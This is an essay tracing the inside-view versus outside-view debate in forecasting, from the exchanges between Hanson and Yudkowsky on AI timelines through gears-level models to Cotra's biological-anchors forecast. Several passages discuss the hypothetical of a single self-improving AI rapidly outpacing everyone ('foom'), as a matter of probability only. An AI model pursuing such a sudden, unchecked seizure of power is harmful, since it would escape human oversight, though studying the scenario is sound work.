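Planners of fusion plants could use figures from fission plants and space missions, but it was less clear which past cases could help forecast the arrival of AI that matches or exceeds human ability. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued about this on and off between 2005 and 2010. Hanson thought that even a crude outside view would improve on what people imagined, while Yudkowsky thought there was no outside view to take. As they argued, "inside view" also came to mean causal reasoning about an event that has no precedent, which the students and transport planners whose forecasts researchers had checked were not doing.

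The argument began on extropy-chat, a mailing list for people who hoped that technology would greatly extend human life and abilities. Both men also wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors of judgment, and the argument continued there and then on LessWrong, which split off from that blog in 2009.

### A question about innovation

In his message of 11 October 2005, Hanson asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the particular process that will produce an innovation, instead of looking at how long similar innovations have taken. The idea follows closely from the story of the curriculum team. Someone who pictures each step towards a new kind of engine leaves out the delays that nobody can foresee, just as the team left out the divorces and the bureaucracy.

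Yudkowsky replied that no past situation was similar enough to AI. He thought an outside view needs data that are nearly "independent and identically distributed", like repeated tosses of one coin. He considered anything looser an analogy, and thought people tend to pick analogies after they have decided what the answer should be. He did not claim that an inside view would give a better date for AI's arrival, and he thought any attempt to put a number on it was bound to fail.

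Hanson proposed a reference class anyway, made up of all the occasions on which someone predicted an event and said that nothing like it had happened before. Researchers could count how many of those events happened and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what the count would show. He asked why the class should not be all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. He also objected that no ready-made list of cases existed, so whoever compiled one would probably remember the cases that suited his thesis. The curriculum expert had faced no such choices, because the comparison with other curriculum teams was obvious. Yudkowsky thought an outside view was available only if one could learn from a statistical paper or an expert what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing.

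Hanson answered that Kahneman and Lovallo had set no such condition. They had warned that people treat important decisions as unique even when they have useful information about other cases. Hanson also pointed out that simple linear models, which add up a few factors with fixed weights, often beat expert intuition, although nobody believes the world is linear. He argued that a crude outside view could similarly be a big improvement.

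Kahneman and Tversky's 1977 report gives some support to each of them. To forecast England's share of a future transport market, they used a reference class that Yudkowsky's rule would have forbidden. But the date of human-level AI resembles their "essentially unique" example of a leukaemia cure more than the completion date of a school textbook.

### A jigsaw puzzle

By 2007 Hanson was applying the distinction to much more than forecasts. *Beware the Inside View* begins with his work on a 1,500-piece jigsaw puzzle. Several times he felt sure he had ruled out every place for a piece, and he was tempted to conclude that many pieces were missing or that some had come from another puzzle. This was possible, since a relative had already done the puzzle and the box was open. But so many wrong pieces seemed unlikely, so he overruled his impression. In the end one piece was missing and none was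 extra. He remembered the same temptation from learning to program, when he would check his code, find no errors, and suspect the computer, though the fault was almost always his.

Hanson suggested that most ways of overcoming bias, and perhaps all of them, involve an outside view overruling an inside view. This broadened the distinction from advice about project forecasts to an account of how people correct nearly any error.

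Hanson's inside view in the jigsaw story was a conclusion about whether a piece fit anywhere, rather than a forecast. He had checked carefully, but he distrusted the conclusion because he had a general sense of how often such conclusions are wrong. Kahneman and Lovallo had already extended the term this way when they applied it to confidence in quiz answers. Hanson had no statistics on jigsaw puzzles, so his outside view was also an impression, though a sensible one. In the comments, he agreed with a reader that the inside view should add information for anyone who can resist relying on it too much.

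### Four jumps in growth

In June 2008 Hanson offered an outside view of the "singularity", the term in these debates for a sudden transformation of the world by machine intelligence. He looked for earlier times when growth had suddenly become much faster and then settled at the new rate. The blog post *How Many Singularities Have There Been?* (2008) quotes his article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, where he wrote that each new era grew 60 to 250 times as fast as the one before. Yudkowsky later listed Hanson's dates and doubling times, and the speed-ups in the last column are calculated from them.

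| What was growing | Start | Time to double | Speed-up over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farmers | 4700 BC | 860 years | about 270 times |
| Industrial economy | about 1730 | 58 years at first, about 15 now | about 57 times, using 15 years |

If the series continued, another jump was perhaps already due, and the change to the new rate would take a few years at most. Hanson forecast that the economy would then double every week to month, which Yudkowsky summarised as every one to two weeks.

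These figures involve more judgment than the table shows. If the economy now doubles every 15 years, a speed-up of 60 to 250 times would make it double every three weeks to three months. To double in one week, it would have to speed up nearly 800 times, more than any jump in the table. The last jump is 57 times if one compares farming with today's economy, but only 15 times if one compares farming with the early industrial economy. So a forecaster who has chosen a reference class still has to choose how to measure its members.

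Hanson accepted that the series might not continue. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI in a long run of blog posts, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series broke off, Hanson gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that it would not continue roughly as before.

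Hanson took AI seriously even while using the outside view. He thought machine intelligence was more likely than not to appear within a century, and an economy that doubles every month would be a greater change than the industrial revolution. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind, which they called "foom". Hanson put the chance of a hand-coded AI suddenly going from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and he took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%. He thought his series made a sudden takeover by one machine unlikely, because growth had sped up across a whole economy and the gains from the two most recent jumps had spread fairly widely.

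### Plato and the moon rocket

Yudkowsky replied almost at once with a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008). In it, Plato repeats an argument from the *Phaedo*. He says that sleep and waking are opposites, and each comes from the other. Life and death are also opposites, so the living must come from the dead, and our souls must exist in the underworld. The other character, Phaecrinon, objects that death and sleep are different. Plato accuses him of taking the inside view. He says that every software manager claims his project is different, and that research has shown such pleas lead to bad forecasts.

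Phaecrinon answers that Kahneman was generalising over things almost as alike as flips of the same coin. Textbook teams run into the same sorts of delay, but whatever happens at death need not work like sleep. Phaecrinon adds that if a resemblance is enough, one could just as well compare life to a candle, which does not light again the day after it burns out.

He also asks how anyone could have built the first rocket to the moon. Very few arrangements of metal and fuel will land there, so the engineers must have known in advance that theirs was one of them. They had no record of earlier moon landings, so they worked it out from how the parts behave. Plato replies that we trust engineers because their calculations have succeeded so often before, which means we should trust the inside view when the outside view supports doing so.

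Plato's answer is strong. It implies that causal models should be trusted only if they have a good record, and in 2008 nobody had a record of predicting what self-improving AI would do. Phaecrinon concedes much of this, admitting that people who don't understand the parts will usually understand the whole even less, and that only very lopsided evidence can justify even a tentative conclusion. He defends the inside view mainly as a way of arguing, because two people who disagree about a mechanism can examine it and test what follows, while two people with different reference classes can only call each other foolish. Yudkowsky ends with Plato's reply that this makes it easier to agree but doesn't make the agreed answer more likely to be right.

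Hanson disliked having his work compared with an argument for the underworld. In *Parsing The Parable* (2008) he wrote that he had never called his outside view the only one or the best one, or said that it overrode every inside view. He thought the two kinds of analysis were usually about equally valuable. He granted that outside views become less useful as uncertainty grows, because people can disagree about which cases to include and how to describe them. But he thought inside views do too, since someone who models an unfamiliar process has to guess which few factors matter and what values they take. He saw no general rule that uncertainty favours the inside view.

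That reply considerably weakens Yudkowsky's case. Phaecrinon shows that a bad analogy is worthless, but not that a causal account of the same poorly understood thing is worth more.

### The weak inside view

Yudkowsky set out his position in *The Weak Inside View* (November 2008). Hanson had asked him whether his theory fitted past growth curves, and the question surprised Yudkowsky because it had not occurred to him that his theory should produce numbers. He explained why by dividing problems into three kinds.

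When engineers can predict each part of a system precisely, they can calculate an outcome that nobody has seen before, such as the path of the first moon rocket. Yudkowsky called this the strong inside view. When a problem has causes similar to those of many earlier ones, and people tend to be optimistic about it, the outside view works better. But when something is new and the underlying causes have changed, he thought the outside view fails too, because people end up arguing about which past cases are similar. He thought the best one can do then is use the weak inside view, which means picturing the causal process and drawing loose conclusions, without numbers, where the evidence falls heavily on one side.

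Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's law, which he stated as computing speed doubling every eighteen months. If AI systems that think a million times faster than people took over chip design and Moore's law continued unchanged, chips would be about a hundred times faster after ten years, but the designers would have had the equivalent of ten million years to think. Yudkowsky found it very hard to believe that they would achieve no more in that time than human engineers do in a decade. The trend had depended on people who think at human speed, so he saw no reason to expect it to continue once they were replaced. He claimed only that progress should become faster, and declined to predict the new doubling time or even that growth would still be exponential.

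In 2008 he was content for others to extend Moore's law to 2015, because he expected no change in what was driving it. He objected only to extending a trend past a change in its causes. That objection is reasonable, and Kahneman had explained the failure of his own team's extrapolation in much the same way.

One reader doubted that the evidence about chips was so lopsided. This reader argued that engineers already used more computing power to design each new generation of chips, and that this had only kept the doubling time about the same because the problems also became harder. The reply shows that an argument from causes can seem conclusive until someone mentions another cause. It does not refute the claim about designers who think a million times faster, since difficulty might not grow enough to cancel that advantage.

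Another reader complained that nobody can refute a prediction without a date. If someone predicts that people will upload their minds to computers and it hasn't happened by 2060, the predictor can still say it will. Yudkowsky answered that he could not give a date he did not know. By 2010, however, he was giving a rough one. When a reader asked what he meant by saying that some AI would "eventually" improve itself explosively, he replied that his probabilities peaked 20 to 40 years ahead and then declined slowly. He could not have reached that range using the weak inside view as he had defined it.

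The weak inside view also had no record of success. Yudkowsky could not think of a historical case in which it and a trend had given different predictions, so he could not say which was usually right. In the debate with Hanson, he argued that nobody could have foreseen the first self-copying molecule by extending trends in the earlier history of the universe, and that one would have had to reason about causes. But he did not claim that he could have foreseen it himself without hindsight, so the example does not show an inside view succeeding.

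### Homework and reference class tennis

Early in 2010, Yudkowsky listed moves that cut off an argument without settling it in *Conversation Halters* (2010), such as claiming that no one can ever know the answer or that everyone's opinion is equally good. Soon afterwards, he argued in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) that people were using the outside view in the same way. He later broadened this complaint into a case against intellectual modesty.

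Yudkowsky allowed that it is sometimes right to stop listening, and gave the example of a student's homework. She planned to finish her last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early, but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. She now plans to finish the next one 8 days early. Records show that many other students have made the same mistake. We can predict that she will finish about a day early, and if she says that this time is different, we can offer her a bet. He compared the assignments to balls from the same barrel. The earlier assignments show both what to expect from the next one and how poorly her plans predict when she will finish.

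Yudkowsky invented these figures, but he based the example on real research. In one of the studies he drew on, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days early but finished one day early, as they said they usually did. For the students who did Buehler and colleagues' computer tutorial, however, the homework rule would have given forecasts that were much too pessimistic. Yudkowsky had chosen homework as a case that suited the outside view, but even there the evidence was weaker than he assumed.

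Yudkowsky then asked what the homework results could tell anyone about AI. Hanson had extrapolated a fifth jump in growth from four earlier ones. Yudkowsky found this interesting but did not accept it, because the four cases were too different from AI. He objected more strongly to the suggestion that people should stop there and treat arguments about the inner workings of a self-improving AI as excuses or showing off. The evidence for stopping there came from students and their deadlines, not from any study of forecasts about new eras of growth.

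A LessWrong user called taw had gone further than Hanson. He classed belief in the singularity with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and said that such beliefs had come true 0% of the time. Yudkowsky called it "reference class tennis" when each side in an argument answers the other's reference class with a different one. To show how easy this was, he added his own class of major changes in how "optimization" (the search for designs that work) happens.

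| Who proposed it | Reference class | Past cases | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs in the coming of a new world | Prophecies such as the apocalypse of Daniel | No transformation |
| Hanson | Sudden jumps in the rate of growth | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | Growth speeds up across the economy |
| Yudkowsky | Great changes in how optimization happens | The origin of life, and the step from evolution's designs to human ones | A break so large that forecasts based on the past look far too cautious |

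Whatever happened, someone could say afterwards that they had chosen the right reference class. Yudkowsky therefore preferred to reason about causes rather than use any reference class, including his own.

The three classes conflict less than they seem to. Taw's class consists of beliefs that a new world is coming, and it measures how often such beliefs are right. It leaves out farming, which transformed the world although no one is known to have predicted it. Hanson's class consists of events and includes only jumps that took place, so it is more informative about what a jump would be like than about whether a particular prediction of one is correct. A forecaster could sensibly use taw's class to lower the probability of a transformation and Hanson's to estimate its speed.

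Taw's estimate of 0% is also too low, even if one accepts his class. If a hundred similar prophecies have failed, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a 1 in 102 chance of coming true, and particular evidence could still raise that a good deal. Taw admitted that the right class can be hard to find, but he thought using one was still far more reliable than guessing without similar cases.

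The comments under Yudkowsky's post contain a better argument for Hanson's side than the homework example. One reader pointed out that in Tetlock's research, simple models had generally predicted political events better than experts, and that experts who relied on one coherent ideology had done particularly badly. These were complicated events with deep causes, such as the instability of the Soviet Union, and on average the experts' understanding of those causes had not improved their forecasts. A reply noted that in the studies of medical experts which Hanson's side liked to cite, the simple models had used the experts' own judgments of each part of the problem and combined them better than the experts did, so those studies only partly support the outside view. Tetlock's results are still a good reason for caution about causal stories.

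### May a forecaster ignore what he knows?

A more formal objection appeared in the comments on the Plato dialogue, apparently from a reader named Peter de Blanc. Let H be a hypothesis, such as that a student will finish on time. Let I be background information, such as how often students do, and let D be the details of this student's case. The probability of H given everything we know is written p(H|D,I). Bayes' theorem tells us how to find it:

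p(H|D,I) is proportional to p(H|I) × p(D|H,I)

We start from p(H|I), the probability of the hypothesis H given only the background information I, and adjust it according to how well H predicts the details D. Someone who ignores the details sets p(H|D,I) equal to p(H|I). This is correct only if the details are irrelevant, that is, equally likely whether H is true or false. Otherwise the forecaster breaks the rule that one should use all the evidence one has.

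For example, suppose 30% of students finish on time, and those who do are twice as likely as the others to have a detailed plan. The odds that a student with such a plan will finish on time are (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × 2, a probability of about 46%, whereas a forecaster who ignores the plan would estimate 30%.

The comment also gave a formal version of reference class tennis. The mathematics doesn't determine which facts belong in I and which in D, so a forecaster can get many different answers by moving facts from one to the other and then ignoring D. A later LessWrong discussion, *In Defense of the Outside View*, included a simpler example. Hardly anyone becomes president of the United States, so an outside view that excluded all facts specific to the case would imply that Barack Obama was not the president.

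The defence of ignoring details is that people weigh them badly. Suppose a forecaster in the student example is so impressed by detailed plans that he thinks they are five times as common among students who finish on time. He will estimate 68%, which is 22 percentage points too high. If he had ignored the plan, he would have been only 16 points too low, so he gains by discarding evidence, which an ideal reasoner never does. If he had thought plans were three times as common, he would have said 56%, which is only 10 points too high, and using the plan would have helped him. Whether to ignore the details therefore depends on how badly people misjudge them, and only research on that kind of question can settle it.

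A reader called alexflint accepted this defence but wanted to limit it. He described the outside view as Bayesian reasoning that deliberately leaves out some evidence to compensate for faults in human thinking, and thought that anyone who proposes to leave evidence out should first show that the fault is present. Researchers had found optimism about essays and Christmas shopping, but he doubted that their results extended far beyond ordinary forecasting. Hanson replied that neither view uses all the evidence, since each concentrates on its own kind. He needed the distinction to warn people that they rely too much on inside evidence compared with outside evidence.

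Kahneman and Tversky's 1977 formula avoided this problem because it discounted the expert's intuitive estimate instead of discarding it. The objection applies to the stricter advice to ignore the details, which was compatible with Kahneman and Lovallo's definition of the outside view. But the formula was not much help with AI, because nobody knew how closely people's intuitions about a singularity correlated with the outcome.

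### Hanson's answer

Hanson thought it unfair to accuse him of wanting to end the argument, since he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's case and had kept discussing it long after his post on growth. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to stop discussion, but maintained that the post had done so by treating reliance on anything other than its approach as a sign of vanity. Another reader sided with Hanson, arguing that a person can say he expects a certain kind of evidence to be poor, and explain why, without refusing to hear it.

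Hanson also now described the two views as a continuum rather than a pair of opposites. Where someone's reasoning falls on it depends on the abstractions, or general concepts, that they use to group things. People towards the outside end reason fairly directly from surface features that have proved useful in many cases, while people towards the inside end use concepts about internal workings and longer chains of inference. Hanson cared about how well grounded the concepts were. His own came from economists who study growth. In 2008 he had complained that Yudkowsky had worked out his concepts for himself, that few other analysts had adopted them, and that nobody had tested them on a wide range of events. He now suggested that he and Yudkowsky examine the record of concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", and ask what details those words leave out.

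This was the most useful proposal in the exchange, because two people can investigate how well a concept has worked even if they disagree about reference classes. Yudkowsky preferred to list the past events without labels and ask how much they implied about AI. He thought the invention of agriculture, described this way, implied very little.

By this time the inside view they were discussing had little in common with the one in the curriculum story. Kahneman's colleagues were too hopeful about a project of their own, and they could have learned this from the records of other teams. Yudkowsky was reasoning from causes about an event that had never happened, and he expected that it might go very badly. Research on the planning fallacy did not show whether such reasoning makes an event seem too likely or too unlikely, or too near or too distant. He had also begun to call his own method the "inside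 view", although Kahneman and Lovallo had used the term for a habit they wanted managers to correct.

One reader proposed collecting past disagreements in which one side had relied on a loose historical comparison, to see how often each side had been right. Yudkowsky expected the outside view to do worse against the weak inside view as the new case became less like the old ones. But he warned that supporters of the outside view could pick their reference classes after the fact, while their opponents could pick out the one person in a crowd who had happened to guess correctly. Famous disputes would also include too many surprising breaks with the past, because people forget the disputes in which the obvious answer was right. He wanted both sides to state in advance what results they expected.

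## The inside view as a causal model, 2013 to 2021

By 2010 Yudkowsky was calling his own method an inside view, though he called it weak and claimed little for it. Over the next ten years other LessWrong writers grew more confident, and came to see a good inside view as a causal model that a person has to learn to build. A planner who merely pictures his project going smoothly does not have such a model.

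### Many outside views and one adjustment

In July 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), tried to move beyond the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky. In *Model combination and adjustment*, Muehlhauser (2013) defined an inside view as a prediction based on a detailed model of how something works. In one of his examples, a planner adds up the time needed for each step of a project and expects it to take six weeks, when similar projects took three months. In another, someone uses knowledge of physics and computing to predict that the speed of single processors will stop doubling around 2005 because of energy use and heat.

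The planner is making the mistake that Kahneman and Lovallo described. But processor speeds did stop doubling in 2004, after decades in which anyone who extended the trend had been right. Muehlhauser therefore agreed with Yudkowsky that an outside view works best when the past cases have causes like those of the new one, and an inside view works best when people understand the causes well and know of few similar cases.

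The processor example is less clear than it looks, because engineers' causal knowledge helped them see where the trend could fail, but they did not forecast that it would. After a reader asked whether anyone had predicted the slowdown, a researcher working for Muehlhauser went through the chip industry's published roadmaps and reported the findings in the comments on *Model Combination and Adjustment*. Engineers had identified the main causes early and had warned that chips might reach a limit between about 2003 and 2005, but the researcher found nobody who had said that they would. The roadmaps of 2001 to 2005 even gave figures for future chip speeds that were far too high, though the industry described these as targets.

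For harder problems, Muehlhauser recommended taking several outside views, weighting each by its relevance, and then adjusting the result with an inside view. A visitor choosing a restaurant in San Francisco might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and his own liking for Asian food, and settle on a Thai restaurant. If he then eats a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour, none of those sources will reflect its effect, but he can predict from how the fruit works that he won't enjoy the meal much.

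Muehlhauser had a technical reason for combining models instead of looking for the right one. In ordinary Bayesian averaging, each model's weight is the probability that it is the one correct model. As evidence builds up, one model can get nearly all the weight, even if every model is wrong and a mixture would predict better. A comment under the post describes tests by Monteith and colleagues in which a method that weighted mixtures of models did better than ordinary Bayesian averaging.

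For AI, this would let a forecaster give some weight to both Hanson's growth jumps and taw's failed prophecies. Muehlhauser also suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others. But the forecaster still has to choose the weights, and under Muehlhauser's rule they depend on which past cases have similar causes. Judging that requires some causal model, so the forecaster is using the inside view well before the final adjustment.

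### Ten percent or one in a thousand

In his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky made a stronger case for trusting one's own reasoning. He argued that an outsider's chance of being right depends on whether people who notice an error can gain by correcting it. An amateur who thinks a share is too cheap is probably wrong, because professional traders would already have bought it. But the governors of a central bank do not lose their own money when policy is bad, so an outsider with a good argument may be right about monetary policy. Yudkowsky thought some economics bloggers had been right about the Bank of Japan. He used the term "modest epistemology" for deferring to experts and base rates without asking how well the system in question works.

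Yudkowsky applied this to base rates in *Hero Licensing* (2017), a supplement to the book. He imagines a conversation in 2010, when he was starting to write a Harry Potter story about rational thinking. A visitor from 2014 says that, among other successes, the story will have more reviews than any of the 500,000 other Harry Potter stories on its website. Yudkowsky's younger self gives success on that scale a 10% chance. Pat Modesto, a character who defends the outside view, says 0.1% would be generous.

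Pat starts from the 500,000 stories. He sets aside 90% as bad and 90% of the rest as uninspired, which leaves 5,000 serious competitors. If Yudkowsky tries hard, he might reach the top tenth of those, so his chance of being the best is about 1 in 500, and competition from other websites lowers it to 1 in 1,000. The younger Yudkowsky gets his figure by imagining bets. He would gladly bet on success at odds of 20 to 1 and would be nervous about taking the other side at 4 to 1. The geometric mean of 20 and 4 is about 9, which gives odds of 9 to 1 against, or a 10% chance.

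Pat then estimates the chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of four things the project needs: 80% for lasting enthusiasm, 50% for writing fast enough, 25% for writing the story as imagined and 50% for learning on the way. The result is 5%. Yudkowsky objects that the factors are not independent, since an enthusiastic author also writes faster. The project can also succeed even if some of them are missing, because people fix things that go wrong. And because people tend to give a middling probability to whatever they are asked about, a critic can make the product as small as they like by listing more factors.

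Kahneman and Tversky had used the same multiplication to explain why builders finish late. But a builder needs every delivery to arrive on time to meet his deadline, whereas an author can recover from a slow month. So whether the multiplication is fair depends on how the parts of the particular project fit together.

Yudkowsky thought demands for a base rate were often about status. He described Pat as asking to see his "hero license", meaning proof that he was already important enough to attempt something difficult. He may be right about some critics, but this doesn't answer Pat's question about what evidence supports 10%.

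Pat also makes the best point for modesty, that being wrong feels just like being right. Yudkowsky replies that anyone can say this on any occasion, so it doesn't separate good judgments from bad ones. That is true, but a defender of modesty can accept it and ask what does separate them. Someone writing a hopeless book can also say that his rivals weren't really trying and that the usual reference class doesn't apply to him. If most people who say this are wrong, a person needs evidence besides his own conviction that he is an exception.

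Yudkowsky points to his calibration. On a ten-question test, he gave ranges that he thought had a 90% chance of containing each answer, and missed one. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because someone whose ranges contained the answer only 80% of the time would still have about a 38% chance of missing at most one. The story's success was a hundred times more likely on his figure than on Pat's, but it is weaker evidence than that ratio suggests. Yudkowsky wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, when he knew how the story had done, and he would have had little reason to write it if the story had flopped.

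A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor thought that *Inadequate Equilibria* began with fair complaints about people who use the outside view to reject theory, but went "a bit overboard" in attacking the outside view itself. A commenter on the EA Forum post *In defence of epistemic modesty* noted that both sides confused using base rates with deferring to experts. A person can work out a base rate without deferring to anyone, so an argument against deferring to experts is not necessarily an argument against base rates.

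### Looking inside the box

The rationalist term for the kind of model Yudkowsky trusted came from Valentine, an instructor at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning. In his May 2017 LessWrong post *Gears in understanding*, he asks the reader to picture a closed box with a gear sticking out at each end. You turn the left gear counterclockwise and want to know which way the right one will turn. Joe looks inside and says clockwise. You have no reason to doubt him, and if more people look and agree, you should become more confident.

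Now suppose you open the box and see five gears in a row. Gears that touch turn in opposite directions, so the first, third and fifth must turn the same way, and the rightmost gear will turn counterclockwise. Either Joe is wrong or you have misunderstood the gears, however many people agree with him.

Valentine suggested three tests for how far a model has gears. If the model turned out to be false, how much else could you infer? Could you imagine one part being different while the rest stayed the same? If you forgot one part, could you work it out from the others? He applied these tests to a child adding 25 and 18. A child who carries the 1 only because the teacher said so could easily imagine a world where nobody carries it, and couldn't work out the rule if she forgot it, whereas a child who knows that the 1 stands for ten could.

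These tests measure how tightly the parts of a model constrain one another, not whether the model is true. Valentine included a section to stress that having gears is different from being good, and he admitted that he had no precise definition. LessWrong's reference page *Gears level* cautions that many things cannot practically be modelled this way.

People are also bad at telling whether their models have gears. A comment under *Gears in understanding* cites research by Rozenblit and Keil, who found that people overestimate how well they understand everyday objects such as toilets and combination locks. Their confidence falls when they have to explain the mechanism step by step. In later studies, asking people to explain how a political policy works made their views more moderate, but asking them for reasons did not. Writing the mechanism down is therefore a useful way to test a feeling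 of understanding before relying on it.

### What happens when a part changes

John Wentworth, another LessWrong writer, gave a more practical definition in *Gears vs Behavior* in 2019. A gears-level model contains claims about the inside of a system that could be false even if the model predicted all of the system's outward behaviour correctly. For example, a box with three gears and a box with five can behave identically, but anyone can tell them apart by opening them and counting the gears.

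Suppose a box contains three gears in a row, with a crank on the first and an output wheel on the last. The first gear has 40 teeth and the last has 20, so each turn of the crank turns the wheel twice. The middle gear affects only the direction. One forecaster has a record of 10,000 turns of the crank, in which the wheel turned twice every time. Another has no record but has counted the teeth. Then a mechanic replaces the 20-tooth gear with an 80-tooth gear.

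| What happens to the box | Forecast from the record | Forecast from the gears |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 turns | 2 turns |
| The output gear now has 80 teeth | 2 turns | 40 ÷ 80 = half a turn |
| Someone throws a switch that disconnects the gears | 2 turns | No movement |

The first forecaster might hear about the change and stop trusting the record, but he couldn't calculate a new answer. The second forecaster could, but only if he knew which part had changed and had counted correctly. If nothing changes, the record is as good as the gears and easier to get.

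Wentworth's real example comes from economics. Almost a century of data showed that unemployment was low when inflation was high, a relationship called the Phillips curve. This suggested that a government could keep unemployment low by keeping inflation high. Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman separately modeled how individual workers and firms would behave, and concluded that the relationship would break down once people expected the inflation. In the 1970s central banks allowed more inflation, and many countries had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

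In 2008, Yudkowsky could not think of a historical case where reasoning about causes and extending a trend gave different predictions. The Phillips curve is such a case, and the people who reasoned about causes published their prediction in advance. But Wentworth chose the example because the prediction came true, so it can't show how many other causal models predicted breakdowns that never happened.

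### The price of a good model

Wentworth's *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*, also from 2019, explains why people often do without such models. Someone who has to get through a maze once can try paths until one works, but someone who has to cross it many times, from different starting points, may do better to study the walls first. If he finds a long unbroken wall with a single gap, he knows that every route from one side to the other goes through that gap. Studying the walls takes time, but he can reuse what he learns.

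People can succeed at a task without understanding why their solution works. Wentworth describes an experiment in which groups moved weights on a wheel to make it roll down a ramp faster. They found faster and faster settings but hardly improved at predicting how other settings would perform. If the ramp had changed, they would probably have had to start again.

He also gave an example of the opposite danger. Indigenous South Americans prepared manioc, a root that contains cyanide, with long procedures whose purpose they might not have been able to explain. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa without the procedures, and people who ate it for years became ill. The Portuguese had a sensible account of how to grow and cook the root, but it didn't include the poison. Knowledge that comes only from a long record can therefore be more useful than an incomplete causal model.

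The talk *When Gears Go Wrong*, by the LessWrong user mr-hire, shows how far opinion had moved. He said that rationalists rarely asked whether gears were a good investment, and usually concluded that they were when they did ask. The answer is not obvious for AI timelines. The first human-level AI will arrive only once, so a forecaster cannot reuse a model of its arrival to predict many such events. For the model to be worth building, he has to use it to revise the forecast as conditions change or to make other decisions.

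### From gears to "inside view"

There is no clear first use of "gears-level" to mean "inside view". In 2008, Yudkowsky was already describing the weak inside view as picturing a causal process, and Muehlhauser's 2013 definition was close to a definition of a causal model. Valentine later wrote that the idea of gears came from a draft chapter in which Yudkowsky explained why outside-view arguments against his Harry Potter story did not persuade him. But Valentine didn't say that gears and the inside view were the same.

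The earliest explicit pairing of "gears level" with "inside view" seems to be in Abram Demski's *Gears Level & Policy Level*, from November 2017, which proposed the first term as a replacement for the second. Demski complained that people treated the inside view as what one naively does before learning better, when building a good one takes considerable skill. At the gears level, a person reasons from first principles and states the model clearly enough for anyone else to calculate the same prediction. Demski proposed replacing "outside view" with "policy level", where a person examines his own habits of thought. A planner who knows he is always late should find out which parts of his plans keep failing, not just add a month.

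In a comment, Demski distinguished the old term from the new one. He imagined someone he dislikes criticising his idea. His inside view, in the sense of how things naively seem to him, is that the criticism is bad, but he has not yet examined how the argument works. He wanted a word for that examination. Later writers who used "inside view" for a gears-level model often dropped this distinction, which was the reason for changing the name.

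The difference matters because Kahneman and Lovallo's warning was about people who imagine scenarios. A member of the curriculum team who pictured the chapters getting written had only that picture for a colleague to inspect. The builder of a gears-level model is supposed to state what each part does, so that others can test the parts separately before the outcome is known. This improves on imagining a scenario but solves only part of the planner's problem. Checking the parts can reveal errors in them, but it may not reveal what the plan left out, such as the divorces and strikes that delay projects.

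### Cotra's forecast

By 2020, the terms "inside view" and "outside view" had become hard to apply, as a forecast by Ajeya Cotra shows. Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft that September on when AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Her model, known as biological anchors, estimates when someone will be able to afford enough computation to train an AI capable of this.

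Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew the amount, so she used comparisons with biology. Her lowest starting point was the computation a brain performs in its first 30 years or so, which is about 10^24 operations if it performs about 10^15 per second. Her highest was the computation performed by all the nervous systems that evolved on the way to humans, about 10^41 operations. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which were for training an artificial neural network roughly as powerful as a brain.

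She then projected how quickly computation would become cheaper, how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed, and how much developers would increase their spending. Suppose the training needs a million times more computation than anyone can now afford, which is about 20 doublings. If computation halves in price every 2.5 years, algorithms halve the requirement every 2.5 years, and spending doubles every two years, the gap closes by 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings a year and disappears in about 15 years. A requirement a thousand times larger adds only about eight years, provided spending keeps growing. Cotra made this calculation for a range of requirements, with a limit on spending, and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

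Yudkowsky attacked the method in a December 2021 essay, calling biological comparisons a trick that never works. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AI's arrival from the date when computers could first draw 20 watts. He thought AI would depend on discoveries about algorithms, which could reduce the computation required by an amount nobody could calculate in advance.

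Yudkowsky also argued from the record of earlier forecasts. He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a comparison with the brain in 1988 to forecast human-level AI around 2010, and that forecasts of AI tend to put it about thirty years away, as Cotra's did. Yudkowsky had objected to reference classes for years, but this argument used one, made up of earlier forecasts by similar methods. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that he valued Cotra's model more for setting rough bounds on the date than for estimating it precisely. That defence is reasonable, but it gives up much of the precision that the model's year-by-year probabilities seemed to offer.

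People could call Cotra's model an inside view because she broke the problem into parts and calculated how they combine. They could equally call it an outside view because she extended trends and relied on an analogy to brains, without explaining how the AI would work. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 list of things people called the outside view included both trends and analogies. Yudkowsky thought the model lacked the gears that mattered most. It only partly fits Wentworth's definition, since it includes checkable claims about prices, spending and algorithms but none about what a transformative AI would contain.

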